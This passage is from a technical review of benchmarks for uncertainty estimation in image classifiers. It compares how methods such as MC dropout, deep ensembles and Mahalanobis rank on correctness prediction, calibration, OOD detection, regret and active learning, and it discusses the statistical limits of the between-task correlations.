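| Selective prediction | area under the accuracy-coverage curve | rAULC and E-AURC, two areas adjusted for accuracy |
| Predicting annotator disagreement | rank correlation | AUROC, plus the Brier and log scores of the predicted class probabilities |
| OOD detection | AUROC | |
| Classification itself | accuracy | |

### Correctness and selective prediction are close to saturated

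Most methods came within 0.014 of the softmax baseline on correctness AUROC. For 1,000 pairs of ImageNet predictions, each with one right and one wrong, switching from the baseline to one of these methods would change the number of correctly ordered pairs by at most 14. Recent methods such as HET-XL did no better than deep ensembles or MC dropout, which are years older.

The exceptions were Mahalanobis, which could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones, and the evidential networks, EDL and PostNet, which were considerably better at it than the rest. But the evidential networks also classified fewer images correctly, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy from all methods.

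The evidential networks no longer led in selective prediction. Every method except Mahalanobis had an area under the accuracy-coverage curve above 0.91, most were within 0.03 of each other, and only a few beat the baseline. Because this area also depends on accuracy, a method can be better than another at finding errors and still have a smaller area, as in this example with invented numbers.

| | Baseline | Evidential network |
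|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.785 | 0.750 |
| Area with a random ordering | 0.785 | 0.750 |
| Area with a perfect ordering | 0.975 | 0.966 |
| Share of the gap that the method closes | 72% | 76% |
| Area under the accuracy-coverage curve | 0.922 | 0.914 |

The evidential network in this example orders its predictions better, but not by enough to make up for its lower accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues draw the practical lesson that designing a system to detect errors differs from designing one to reduce them.

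The paper calls both tasks saturated and considers the best methods ready for deployment. On ImageNet, the methods perform similarly but still have room to improve. With the baseline's accuracy of 78.5%, an area of 0.91 is only about two thirds of the way from a random ordering to a perfect one. On CIFAR-10, the areas are close to the maximum, above 0.99 for every method but Mahalanobis, largely because the classifiers make so few mistakes.

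If eighteen methods catch errors about equally well, their exact ranking on that task hardly matters to someone choosing a method, and neither does a difference between that ranking and the ranking on another task.

### Calibration has different winners

Laplace and temperature scaling beat the baseline on ECE but not on correctness AUROC. Both use held-out data to adjust their confidence, which Mucsányi and colleagues compare to the way Mahalanobis specializes in OOD detection. Temperature scaling is the clearest case because it barely changes the order of the predictions, so it can hardly improve anything except the probabilities.

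But a different method, EDL, had the best log score for correctness on ImageNet at every level of image corruption. Its strong correctness AUROC probably helped, because the log score depends on more than calibration. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble had the best log score in nearly every setting. So on ImageNet, which method gives the best probabilities depends on the metric.

### OOD detection and human disagreement

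The methods differed much more in OOD detection. Mahalanobis was the best at separating ordinary ImageNet photos from mildly corrupted ones. DDU, which also fits Gaussians to the network's features, was the worst, with an AUROC of 0.675. Tuning evidently mattered more than their similar designs, because Mahalanobis had been trained on corruptions of this same strength and was no longer the best on stronger ones.

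Among the methods that produce a distribution of predictions, the shallow ensemble was the best OOD detector, but only with a well-chosen aggregator. Its performance fell to the level of the baseline when Mucsányi and colleagues used mutual information, the theoretically recommended score for this task. For GP, the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is supposed to measure ambiguity, detected corrupted photos notably better than the scores based on disagreement between predictions. The published results use the best aggregator for each method and task, so the result for a method like the shallow ensemble is the best of up to fourteen on each task, while Mahalanobis had only one.

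OOD detection is also different from catching errors on unfamiliar inputs. As the corruption grew stronger, the ImageNet networks' accuracy fell below 25%, yet their correctness AUROC stayed almost constant. The scores still separated right answers from wrong ones on damaged photos, even though they were mediocre at telling which photos were damaged. A score can be good at one task and not the other because networks still classify many mildly damaged photos correctly, and a good error detector should not flag those. On CIFAR-10, however, correctness AUROC fell along with accuracy.

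The results for human disagreement were almost the reverse of those for OOD detection. On ImageNet, nearly all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of the annotators' labels. Mahalanobis, the best OOD detector, had a correlation of about zero. Mucsányi and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a score that changes with damage to a photo but not with its ambiguity measures only one thing. They suggest pairing it with the softmax baseline, which changes with ambiguity. Across images, the two scores have a rank correlation of only 0.15.

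Even within this task, the ranking of methods depended on the metric and the dataset. On ImageNet, the order changed when the methods only had to separate images with some disagreement among human labels from images with none. On CIFAR-10 it hardly changed. SWAG and the loss-predicting network were below the baseline on ImageNet but among the best on CIFAR-10. Mucsányi and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the two sets of human labels were collected differently, but rankings on most of their other metrics also differed considerably between the datasets.

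### One method near the top on every task

The first version of the paper, from February 2024, covered only eleven methods on ImageNet, but it includes a table of their ranks. The ranks for five of its seven metrics are shown here. A dash means the method's score isn't a probability, so it has no ECE.

| Method | Correctness | Selective prediction | Human disagreement | ECE | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
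| MC dropout | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Deep ensemble | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Shallow ensemble | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GP | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| SNGP | 5 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Softmax baseline | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Laplace | 7 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| HET-XL | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Extra output for correctness | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Extra output for loss | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | 8 |
| Mahalanobis | 11 | 11 | 11 | – | 1 |

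MC dropout is in the top three in every column, and it came second on the two metrics left out here, the Brier and log scores. Mucsányi and colleagues recommended it in that version, along with deep ensembles, as a good compromise for users who don't know their task in advance. In this table, the best method changes from task to task, but MC dropout was a good choice for all of them.

Some between-task correlations that aren't in the paper can be calculated from the ranks. The values below are Spearman correlations for all eleven methods and for the ten other than Mahalanobis.

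| Pair of tasks | Eleven methods | Without Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and selective prediction | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Selective prediction and human disagreement | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Correctness and OOD detection | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Selective prediction and OOD detection | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Human disagreement and OOD detection | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Mahalanobis strongly affects how well the task rankings agree because it ranks first on OOD detection and last on three other tasks. Without it, the ranking for correctness prediction agrees with the one for OOD detection about as well as with the one for selective prediction. The rankings for selective prediction and OOD detection still agree little, mostly because the baseline and HET-XL do well on selective prediction and poorly on OOD detection, while SNGP does the reverse.

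These figures are only a rough guide, because some of the ranks depend on tiny differences and the results changed between versions. For example, the baseline's rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.516 in the first version, higher than for nearly all methods in the final one. The final version also added EDL and PostNet, whose unusual results on correctness could change the correlations.

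### The correlation matrices

The final paper shows its correlation matrices as coloured grids and describes them in words. The main matrix shows Pearson correlations between eight metrics on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues call these correlations "only medium" and see barely any clusters of metrics, except that the area under the accuracy-coverage curve clusters with accuracy. All the metrics except OOD detection correlate with each other to some extent. The Spearman matrix looks similar.

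The appendix describes two clusters in the same matrix. One contains correctness AUROC and related metrics. The other contains accuracy and the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, and the scores for human disagreement correlate with it. The first version of the paper also reported two clusters. In one, correctness AUROC, ECE, and the Brier and log scores for correctness had rank correlations between 0.707 and 0.948 with each other. That version reported no notable connection between this cluster and the one containing accuracy.

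"Barely any clusters" and "two clusters" can both be fair descriptions of the same correlation matrix. If nearly all the correlations are positive and those within some groups are a little higher than the rest, the number of clusters depends on how high the reader thinks correlations must be for a group to count as one. But a reader who sees only the main text will think the metrics have less structure than the appendix describes.

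The larger matrix includes rAULC and E-AURC, which both measure selective prediction after adjusting for accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues found that E-AURC was highly correlated with the unadjusted area, while rAULC had a correlation of 0.98 with correctness AUROC.

The formulas explain why two metrics for one task ended up in different clusters. For a classifier with accuracy $a$ and an area of $A$ under its accuracy-coverage curve, the usual definitions amount to

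$$\text{E-AURC} = a(1-\ln a) - A, \qquad \text{rAULC} = \frac{A - a}{-a\ln a}$$

E-AURC measures how far a method's ordering is from a perfect one, so lower is better. rAULC is the share of the gap between a random and a perfect ordering that the method closes, so higher is better. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, rAULC equals 1 minus the normalized area that Paplhám and colleagues use.

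The size of that gap, $-a\ln a$, depends on accuracy: it is 0.19 at 78.5% accuracy and 0.25 at 70%. If one method at each accuracy closes 70% of its gap, the two have the same rAULC, but their E-AURCs are 0.057 and 0.075, so the less accurate classifier looks worse. rAULC removes most of the effect of accuracy, while E-AURC removes only part of it. rAULC therefore mainly measures how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones, as correctness AUROC does.

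The clusters in the matrix therefore partly follow from whether a metric rewards accuracy, and not just from what a user wants to do with the score. A low correlation between correctness AUROC and the unadjusted area could simply mean that the methods differ in accuracy, rather than that catching errors and abstaining need different kinds of uncertainty. The OOD detection results are harder to explain this way, because OOD AUROC doesn't depend on whether the classifier's answers are right.

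On CIFAR-10, Mucsányi and colleagues again found that OOD detection was separate from the other metrics. They write that it "repels" the other clusters, presumably meaning that the correlations were negative. Human disagreement formed its own cluster there instead of grouping with accuracy.

### Which scores are in the matrix

The matrices have one data point for each combination of a method and one of the three aggregators based on the top probability. The first aggregator averages the predictions and subtracts the top probability from 1. The second averages the logarithms of the probabilities, turns the results back into probabilities that sum to 1, and subtracts the largest from 1. The third takes the top probability of each prediction and subtracts their average from 1. According to the general description of the procedure, every matrix in the paper uses these three. The appendix on CIFAR-10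 mentions all aggregators instead, but that can't be literally true of a matrix that contains ECE.

It is less clear how the single-score methods are counted. With only one prediction per input, there is nothing to average, so all three aggregators give the same number. The softmax baseline therefore contributes either one data point or three identical ones. If each single-score method contributes three, the ImageNet matrix has 54 points, and the 18 from these methods contain only six different sets of results.

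Mahalanobis is the most important case. In the task-by-task results it uses its own distance score, which isn't a probability and so can't have an ECE. According to the appendix, the matrix uses the three aggregators for all methods. If that is literally true, Mahalanobis is represented by the top softmax probability of the network it was built on, which makes it roughly a second copy of the baseline. Otherwise, it isn't in the matrix at all. Either way, the matrix appears to omit both its distance score and DDU's feature density.

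Because the matrix uses top probabilities for every task, Mahalanobis alone can't explain the low correlation between OOD detection and the other tasks, whereas it partly did in the rank table above. In this respect, the finding is stronger than it looks. But the matrix also leaves out every score based on disagreement between predictions, including several meant mainly for OOD detection. The first version of the paper warned that the correlations of OOD detection and ECE with other metrics were sensitive to the choice of aggregator. The matrix therefore applies to users who rely on top probabilities throughout, and those who can choose a different aggregator for each task might see more or less agreement between tasks.

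### How well the results support the conclusion

Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that there is no general uncertainty, only a spectrum of tasks, and that users should define their task precisely and choose an estimator for it. Their results are good evidence for part of this, since no method they tested was best at everything and the gaps between methods on OOD detection and calibration were large enough to matter. The clearest example is Mahalanobis, which was the best at detecting corrupted photos but close to useless for finding the classifier's errors or ambiguous images.

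The correlation matrix is weaker evidence that the best method depends on the task, because a medium correlation is compatible with one method coming second on every task, which is close to what MC dropout did in the first version. Some of the low correlations may reflect accuracy, and others involve tasks on which most methods were nearly tied. The experiment also covers only networks that had finished training and only two image datasets, since few others have several human labels per image. Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge both limits and note that the results might differ for models trained on little data.

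Running time also matters to anyone who wants to use one method for everything. On ImageNet, MC dropout took about 35 times as long per batch of images as the softmax baseline, and the deep ensemble took about 8 times as long. In the first version of their paper, Mucsányi and colleagues suggested starting with the baseline if that is too slow. The baseline ranked third of eleven on selective prediction and on human disagreement, but seventh of nine on ECE and ninth of eleven on OOD detection.

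## Do newer benchmarks find the same disagreement?

Two benchmarks from 2026 also found that the best method changes with the task. The more informative one, by Paplhám and colleagues, includes correlations between tasks on ten datasets. The method rankings are almost identical for some pairs of tasks and nearly unrelated for others. Agreement between metrics can also depend on the network. In an older study of 523 ImageNet networks, the correlation between two metrics changes sign from one family of networks to another.

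### A task based on regret

Researchers usually test epistemic uncertainty with OOD detection or active learning. Paplhám and colleagues point out that common epistemic scores, such as mutual information, estimate regret, the avoidable part of the expected loss. They therefore added a task that tests how well a score identifies regret.

Calculating regret requires the true label probabilities, but ordinary datasets have only one label per image. Paplhám and colleagues use datasets with several human labels per image and treat the distribution of those labels as the true probabilities. The table below extends one of their examples to three photos of cats and dogs, with the log score (using natural logarithms) as the loss.

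| Photo | Annotators who chose "cat" | Network's probability of "cat" | Expected loss | Lowest possible loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photo | 100% | 95% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Blurred photo | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Rare breed | 100% | 55% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The network has its highest loss on the blurred photo, but no classifier could do better there, because the annotators are evenly split. Its loss on the rare breed is entirely regret, so a second opinion from a better classifier would help.

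The two photos also show how the regret task differs from selective prediction. Dropping the blurred photo first gives a lower average loss, but dropping the photo of the rare breed first gives a lower average regret.

The regret-coverage curve plots the average regret of the kept inputs against the fraction kept. Suppose an uncertainty score equals the expected loss exactly, which would make it ideal for selective prediction. The user then keeps the sharp photo first, adds the rare breed and finally adds the blurred photo. The average regret of the kept photos is 0.05, then 0.32, then 0.22, and the area under the curve is the average of these three values, 0.197. The best possible order for regret starts with the blurred photo and ends with the rare breed, for an area of 0.081. A random order has an expected area of 0.216. The normalized area is therefore

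$$\frac{0.197 - 0.081}{0.216 - 0.081} = 0.86$$

In this example, a perfect score for selective prediction is only a little better than random on the regret task. Real datasets contain many easy photos and fewer extreme cases, so the two tasks are usually much closer.

Regret also depends on the loss. If 90% of annotators choose "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 55%, the regret is 0.29 under the log score and 0.245 under the Brier score summed over all classes. Under 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the regret is 0 because the network still picks the most likely class.

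### Two groups of tasks on CIFAR-10H

On CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues compared the same fourteen methods as in the NatPN example above. Each method used a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with three random seeds, and its epistemic score for every task. All tasks except active learning used the same trained networks. The table shows the Spearman correlations between the tasks, with the log score as the loss for selective prediction and regret.

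| | Near-OOD detection | Far-OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-OOD detection | 0.92 | | | |
| Active learning | 0.34 | 0.35 | | |
| Selective prediction | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.27 | |
| Regret | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |

Near- and far-OOD detection form one group. A method that is good at spotting photos from CIFAR-100 also tends to be good at spotting the very different images in the far sets, which are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Selective prediction and regret form a second group, and active learning doesn't clearly belong to either.

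The eight correlations outside these two pairs are all 0.35 or lower. With fourteen methods, a Spearman correlation below 0.53 isn't significantly different from zero at the 5% level, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.35 could easily be due to chance. The true correlations could be zero or moderately positive, but they are very unlikely to be as high as those within the two pairs.

Changing the loss can affect the ranking about as much as changing the task. The regret rankings under the log score, the Brier score and 0/1 loss have correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44. The best method for regret therefore depends on the loss. The evidential network, for example, ranks first under the log score, second under 0/1 loss and thirteenth under the Brier score. The selective prediction rankings depend less on the loss, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.86. The correlation between the selective prediction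 and regret rankings also varies with the loss, from 0.95 under 0/1 loss to 0.64 under the Brier score.

The use of epistemic scores for every task doesn't seem to explain the disagreement between selective prediction and near-OOD detection. People normally use total uncertainty for selective prediction, and Paplhám and colleagues also list results for it. If selective prediction uses total uncertainty and near-OOD detection keeps the epistemic score, the correlation between the two tasks falls from 0.30 to 0.13 under the log score and rises from 0.40 to 0.46 under 0/1 loss.

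### The same tasks on other datasets

Paplhám and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight real image datasets from the DCIC collection, which covers areas such as microscopy, plankton and tree species. This time they fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet and added a fifteenth method, a second version of DropConnect. The unfamiliar images for each dataset came from the other DCIC datasets.

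Another dataset, APPA-REAL, contains face photos along with several people's guesses of each person's age. The network predicts a probability for every age from 0 to 100, and the loss is the error in years. The near-OOD images are drawn faces, doll faces and animal faces, and the far-OOD images are ordinary photos from ImageNet and a collection of scenes.

The DCIC column gives the median and range over five datasets. Paplhám and colleagues left the other three out of their medians because the regret rankings varied too much between seeds. In cells with two values, the first is for near-OOD detection and the second for far-OOD.

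| Pair of tasks | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near- and far-OOD detection | 0.92 | – | 0.74 |
| Selective prediction and regret | 0.96 | 0.81 (0.25 to 0.98) | 0.92 |
| OOD detection and regret | 0.18, 0.04 | 0.21 (−0.05 to 0.52) | 0.64, 0.47 |
| Active learning and regret | 0.18 | −0.06 (−0.26 to 0.12) | −0.08 |
| OOD detection and active learning | 0.34, 0.35 | −0.21 (−0.30 to 0.64) | 0.21, 0.31 |

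The two groups from CIFAR-10H mostly reappear on these datasets. Selective prediction and regret usually favour the same methods, and active learning and regret aren't strongly correlated on any of the datasets. OOD detection is less consistent. Its correlation with active learning is 0.64 on one of the tree datasets and −0.30 on Benthic, another DCIC dataset, so a study of only one dataset could have concluded either that the two tasks favour similar methods or that they don't.

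On APPA-REAL, methods with better regret scores also tended to be better at near-OOD detection (a correlation of 0.64), but none was good at both. The fourteen methods had near-OOD AUROCs between 0.480 and 0.675, so even the best was mediocre at telling real faces from dolls and drawings. A simple classifier trained on examples of both kinds separated them with an AUROC of 0.98 using the same features, although part of that success came from differences in style between the two photo collections.

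The agreement also depends on the labels used for training. For DCIC, Paplhám and colleagues trained each network once on the most common label for each image and once on the full annotator distribution. On the tree dataset Treeversity#6, the correlation between selective prediction and regret was 0.98 after training on single labels, but only 0.25 after training on annotator distributions. The images, methods and two tasks were the same in both cases.

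The likely reason is that a network trained on annotator distributions learns which images are ambiguous. On Treeversity#6, regret, the avoidable part of the loss, made up 59% of the typical network's loss after training on single labels and 23% after training on annotator distributions. Abstaining on high loss and abstaining on high regret remove much the same images when most of the loss is avoidable, but different images when most of it comes from ambiguity. The correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H, where the networks learned from single labels, may therefore not apply to a classifier trained on annotator distributions.

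### Two methods with opposite strengths

Much of the disagreement in the average results over the eight DCIC datasets comes from two methods, DDU and MFVI. DDU had the highest average AUROC for OOD detection, 0.92, but its average regret area was 0.95, which ranked fourteenth of fifteen and was hardly better than a random ordering. MFVI had the second-best regret area, 0.51, but its OOD AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

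Across all fifteen methods, these two sets of averages have a Spearman correlation of 0.16. Without DDU and MFVI, it is 0.64. The second figure overstates the agreement, because leaving out the two methods whose ranks differ most will raise almost any correlation. Still, the two rankings of the other thirteen methods agree much better than 0.16 suggests. BatchEnsemble, for example, had the best average regret area and the third-best OOD AUROC, so it would have been a sensible choice for someone who needed both. In the 2024 rank table, Mahalanobis reduced the agreement between rankings in a similar way to DDU and MFVI.

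No method was best on every dataset, even on the regret task alone. When models were trained on annotator distributions, BatchEnsemble had the lowest regret area on three of the eight datasets, and no method led on more. When they were trained on single labels, the evidential network had the lowest regret area on seven of the eight. A user who knows the task but not the kind of training labels could easily pick the wrong method.

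### Perfect knowledge of regret is a poor guide to labelling

Methods could rank differently on two tasks because every available method is inaccurate in its own way. Paplhám and colleagues tested this explanation for regret and active learning. Their datasets have several labels for every candidate image, so they could calculate each image's true regret and request labels for the images with the highest values. If better estimates of regret improved active learning, this should have worked very well.

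On DCIC, the network usually started with 500 labelled images and got 500 more in each of eight rounds. With single labels, choosing images by true regret gave worse results than random choice in every seed on six of the seven usable datasets. With annotator distributions, the results stayed within 3% of random choice.

Simple scores from the same network did better than true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. One of these scores is the margin, the gap between the two highest class probabilities, where a smaller gap means more uncertainty. On the plankton images with single labels, choosing by margin gave an average accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 87.2% for random choice and 85.6% for true regret.

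This is stronger evidence than a low correlation between two rankings, which could disappear with better methods. Even a perfect regret score would be a poor way to choose images to label on these datasets. APPA-REAL is a partial exception, because labelling by true regret reduced the error more than random choice did for all fourteen methods. For ten of them, though, one of the method's own scores reduced it further.

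### The probly benchmark on ImageNet

Hofman and colleagues used probly to test methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They included credal methods, which Mucsányi and colleagues didn't test. For selective prediction, they ranked inputs by total uncertainty wherever a method defines it, and measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy against the fraction of inputs dropped. For far-OOD detection, they used epistemic uncertainty to separate ImageNet photos from close-ups of textures and from iNaturalist photos of plants and animals.

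| Method | Selective prediction | Far-OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | highly competitive | clearly beaten by several methods |
| Deep ensemble and the credal method CreRL | – | clearly better than the single network |
| Evidential methods (EDL and PostNet) | consistently worse than the single network | among the worst |

Only a few methods beat the single network at selective prediction, including both credal methods and methods that output a distribution of predictions. Hofman and colleagues suggest that how the underlying ensemble is built matters more for this task than the mathematical form of its uncertainty.

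The result for the single network matches the ImageNet comparison from 2024, where the softmax baseline also did much better at selective prediction than at OOD detection. The two groups wrote their own software and used different unfamiliar images, so this is an independent replication. It suggests that a single network may be enough for a user who only wants to abstain on doubtful inputs, while a user who expects unfamiliar inputs has a much better reason to use an ensemble.

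Hofman and colleagues report results for each task, not correlations between tasks, and their main findings don't show whether such a correlation would be high or low. The single network does well on one task and poorly on the other, which would lower the correlation, but the evidential methods do poorly on both, which would raise it.

The results for evidential methods also suggest that a ranking from one benchmark may not hold on another. Hofman and colleagues found these methods worse than a single network at selective prediction on ImageNet, but Paplhám and colleagues found the evidential network the best of fourteen methods at selective prediction on CIFAR-10H. The two benchmarks differ in metric as well as dataset, since Hofman and colleagues used a raw area and Paplhám and colleagues used a normalized one. The evidential network was only twelfth in accuracy on CIFAR-10, which would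 put it at a disadvantage on a raw area.

The two benchmarks from 2026 aren't independent. Paplhám and colleagues used probly's implementations of the methods and most of its trained CIFAR-10 networks, and some of the researchers worked on both papers. A fault in one of probly's implementations would probably affect both benchmarks.

### Comparing networks instead of methods

Researchers were correlating uncertainty metrics across many models before these benchmarks appeared. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What can we learn from the selective prediction and uncertainty estimation performance*, tested 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. They mostly used the same score, the top softmax probability, so the differences came from the networks and their training rather than the uncertainty method.

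Across all 523 networks, correctness AUROC and calibration (ECE with its sign reversed) had a moderate Spearman correlation of 0.44, but different families of networks showed opposite patterns. In the table, XCiT is a type of vision transformer, and "undistilled" means that the network didn't learn by imitating another network's outputs.

| Networks | Number | AUROC and calibration | AUROC and accuracy | Calibration and accuracy |
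|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 523 | 0.44 | 0.03 | nearly 0 |
| ResNet | 33 | 0.74 | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| XCiT, undistilled | 28 | −0.76 | −0.68 | 0.89 |

The ResNets that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones were usually better calibrated too. Among the XCiTs, the more accurate networks were better calibrated but worse at ranking their answers. The correlation between calibration and ranking therefore depends on which models are tested as much as on the metrics. Benchmarks of uncertainty methods have the same problem, since they compare only fourteen to nineteen methods and there is no obvious rule for which ones to include.

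Galil and colleagues also disagree with the 2024 benchmark about temperature scaling. They found that it improved AUROC for most networks, whereas Mucsányi and colleagues found no improvement over their baseline. The effect varied across networks, which a test on a single ResNet-50 can't show. AUROC tended to improve for networks that needed a temperature below 1 and to get worse for those that needed one above 1.

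The other method, MC dropout, reduced correctness AUROC by 0.007 to 0.023 in all eleven networks that Galil and colleagues tested, although it ranked first on this metric in the first version of the 2024 benchmark. The aggregator might explain part of the conflict, because Galil and colleagues used entropy for MC dropout and the top probability for the unmodified networks. They also report that MC dropout did well at detecting images from unfamiliar classes, so in their experiments it helped with that task while making correctness prediction worse.

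Those OOD results come from a companion paper, *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), which covers 525 networks. For each network, the researchers sorted thousands of classes that aren't in its training data by how confident the network was about their images, then built eleven tests of increasing difficulty. On the hardest test, all the networks performed close to chance.

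Networks that were more accurate, or better at ranking their right answers above wrong ones, also tended to detect unfamiliar classes better. This differs from the 2024 ImageNet results, in which OOD detection was separate from the other metrics. One plausible reason is that a better network has better internal features, which help with every task. Benchmarks of uncertainty methods try to hold the network constant, so they remove most of this shared advantage. Another plausible reason is that each network used the same score for both tasks, while uncertainty methods differ in the scores they produce.

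Galil and colleagues found that some vision transformers (ViTs) beat all other types of network on AUROC, ECE and detecting unfamiliar classes. One of them could classify 47% of ImageNet images with 99% accuracy. But the best individual network still depended on the metric. A large ViT had the highest AUROC, while a very small one was the best calibrated.

For catching errors, the choice of network may matter more than the choice of uncertainty method. Correctness AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 across the 523 networks. In the 2024 benchmark on the same dataset, most uncertainty methods scored within 0.014 of the softmax baseline.

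## Could the disagreement come from something other than the task?

Some of the disagreement can come from sources other than the task. A benchmark can produce a low correlation between tasks if it compares too few methods, trains each network too few times, or includes methods that differ in accuracy or tuning. For OOD detection and regret on CIFAR-10H, random variation between training runs explains almost none of the disagreement. Differences in accuracy and in the choice of uncertainty score explain a lot of it under 0/1 loss, but very little under the log score.

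### Fourteen methods are not many

The Spearman correlation of 0.18 that Paplhám and colleagues found between near-OOD detection and regret comes from only fourteen methods. A standard way to get a rough 95% confidence interval is to transform the correlation, add and subtract a margin that depends on the number of methods $n$, and transform the two ends back:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

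Here $z$ is 0.18 and the margin is 0.59, so the interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.65. The rankings of methods on the two tasks could be mildly opposed, or they could agree fairly well.

The small sample can't explain the whole pattern, though, because some pairs of tasks really do agree better than others. The correlation between selective prediction and regret is 0.96, and the same formula gives it an interval of roughly 0.87 to 0.99, well above the interval for the correlation of 0.18.

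Including more methods would help, but a benchmark would need about 29 for an 80% chance of a significant result if the true correlation were 0.5, and about 85 if it were 0.3.

The interval also assumes that the methods are a random sample from a larger population, which they aren't. Researchers include methods that are well known or already in their software library, and many of these are closely related. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, MC dropout appears twice with different settings, three of the fourteen methods are ensembles or partial ensembles, and three output a Dirichlet distribution. The Laplace approximation and one version of MC dropout start from the same trained network. Fourteen related methods provide less information than fourteen unrelated ones, so the interval is probably too narrow.

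Leaving out any one method does not make the correlation high. It changes from 0.18 to a value between −0.03 (without NatPN, the outlier) and 0.31 (without SWAG or SNGP).

Adding several aggregators per method, as Mucsányi and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. If each of their eighteen ImageNet methods had three identical rows, the correlation would be the same as with eighteen rows, but a confidence interval calculated from 54 rows would be about half as wide. The correlation needed for significance would fall from 0.47 to 0.27 without any new evidence. The rows can be nearly identical even for methods that produce a distribution of predictions. HET-XL, for example, has about the same correctness AUROC on ImageNet with every aggregator.

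### Differences between training runs

Two networks trained with different random seeds get slightly different results. If these differences are large compared with the differences between methods, the rankings are partly random, and the rankings from two tasks are likely to differ even if the tasks favour the same methods.

Comparing two seeds on the same task shows how large this effect is. On CIFAR-10H, the method rankings from two seeds have Spearman correlations between 0.82 and 0.99, depending on the task and loss. For near-OOD detection the value is 0.91 and for regret under the log score it is 0.93. A classic formula for measurement error relates these values to the between-task correlation. If $a_x$ and $a_y$ are the seed agreements for the two tasks, then

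$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{a_x\,a_y}$$

Dividing 0.18 by $\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.93}$ gives 0.20, so noise barely lowers the correlation. The formula corrects too much, because the published ranking averages three seeds and is more stable than a ranking from one seed. For selective prediction and regret, it raises the correlation from 0.96 to 1.03, although a correlation can't exceed 1.

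The formula assumes that the noise in the two tasks is independent, which isn't quite true because both tasks use the same trained networks. It also covers only the noise that changes from seed to seed. All the CIFAR-10H networks are tested on the same 10,000 images with the same human labels, so a different set of images or annotators might change the rankings more than a new seed does.

On the DCIC datasets, each seed also gets a different set of test images, and agreement between seeds is lower. It is lowest on QualityMRI, where the agreement between two seeds on the regret ranking is only 0.02. This dataset has only about 60 test images and about 250 others. After training on annotator distributions, regret also makes up just 5% of the typical network's loss, so there's little regret to rank.

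On QualityMRI, the correlation of −0.27 between selective prediction and regret provides very little evidence that the tasks conflict, because the rankings vary so much between seeds. Agreement between two seeds on the selective prediction ranking is only 0.49. The formula predicts a correlation of only about 0.10 between single-seed rankings for the two tasks, even if both favoured exactly the same methods. When the networks learn from single labels instead, agreement between seeds on regret is 0.74, and the correlation between the two tasks is 0.90.

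On Treeversity#6, the rankings for the same two tasks also agree much less when the networks learn from annotator distributions. But noise in the regret ranking can't be the main reason here, because the regret rankings from two seeds still agree at 0.82.

Eight methods have nearly equal near-OOD AUROCs on CIFAR-10, but their order is mostly not random. For five of them, the standard deviation between seeds is 0.003 or less. SubEnsemble is the exception, with a standard deviation of 0.029, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the eight.

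Nearly saturated tasks are a bigger worry. Suppose one task clearly separates ten methods, while on a second task the top eight differ only by noise and the two worst are the same as on the first. Noise puts the top eight in a random order on the second task, so the Spearman correlation averages 0.49 even though no pair of methods truly reverses order between the tasks. The noise formula only raises this to 0.70, because the eight methods have no true order on the second task that could match their order on the first.

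Correctness prediction and selective prediction on ImageNet look a lot like this second task, since most methods were within a few hundredths of the baseline. Some of the "only medium" correlations in the 2024 matrix could therefore reflect near-ties between methods. The matrix doesn't show how well two seeds agree, so it's hard to tell how many do.

### Accuracy and the choice of metric

Accuracy is a more serious rival explanation. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a method changes the classifier, it also changes which errors the uncertainty score has to detect, so making the classifier worse can make the score look better.

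For example, suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and its correctness AUROC is 0.80. A new training method causes ten more mistakes, all with higher uncertainty than every right answer. Accuracy falls to 80%, but the AUROC rises to about 0.90 because half of the errors are now easy to detect.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge the score and the classifier together, using the raw area under the risk-coverage curve. Paplhám and colleagues want to judge the score alone, so they normalize the area. The choice between raw and normalized area can reverse a result, as in these CIFAR-10H values. Regret is computed under the log score, and lower areas are better.

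| Method | Accuracy | Normalized regret area | Rank | Raw regret area | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.903 | 0.153 | 1 | 0.814 | 14 |
| SWAG | 0.900 | 0.246 | 2 | 0.112 | 1 |
| SNGP | 0.946 | 0.370 | 3 | 0.122 | 2 |
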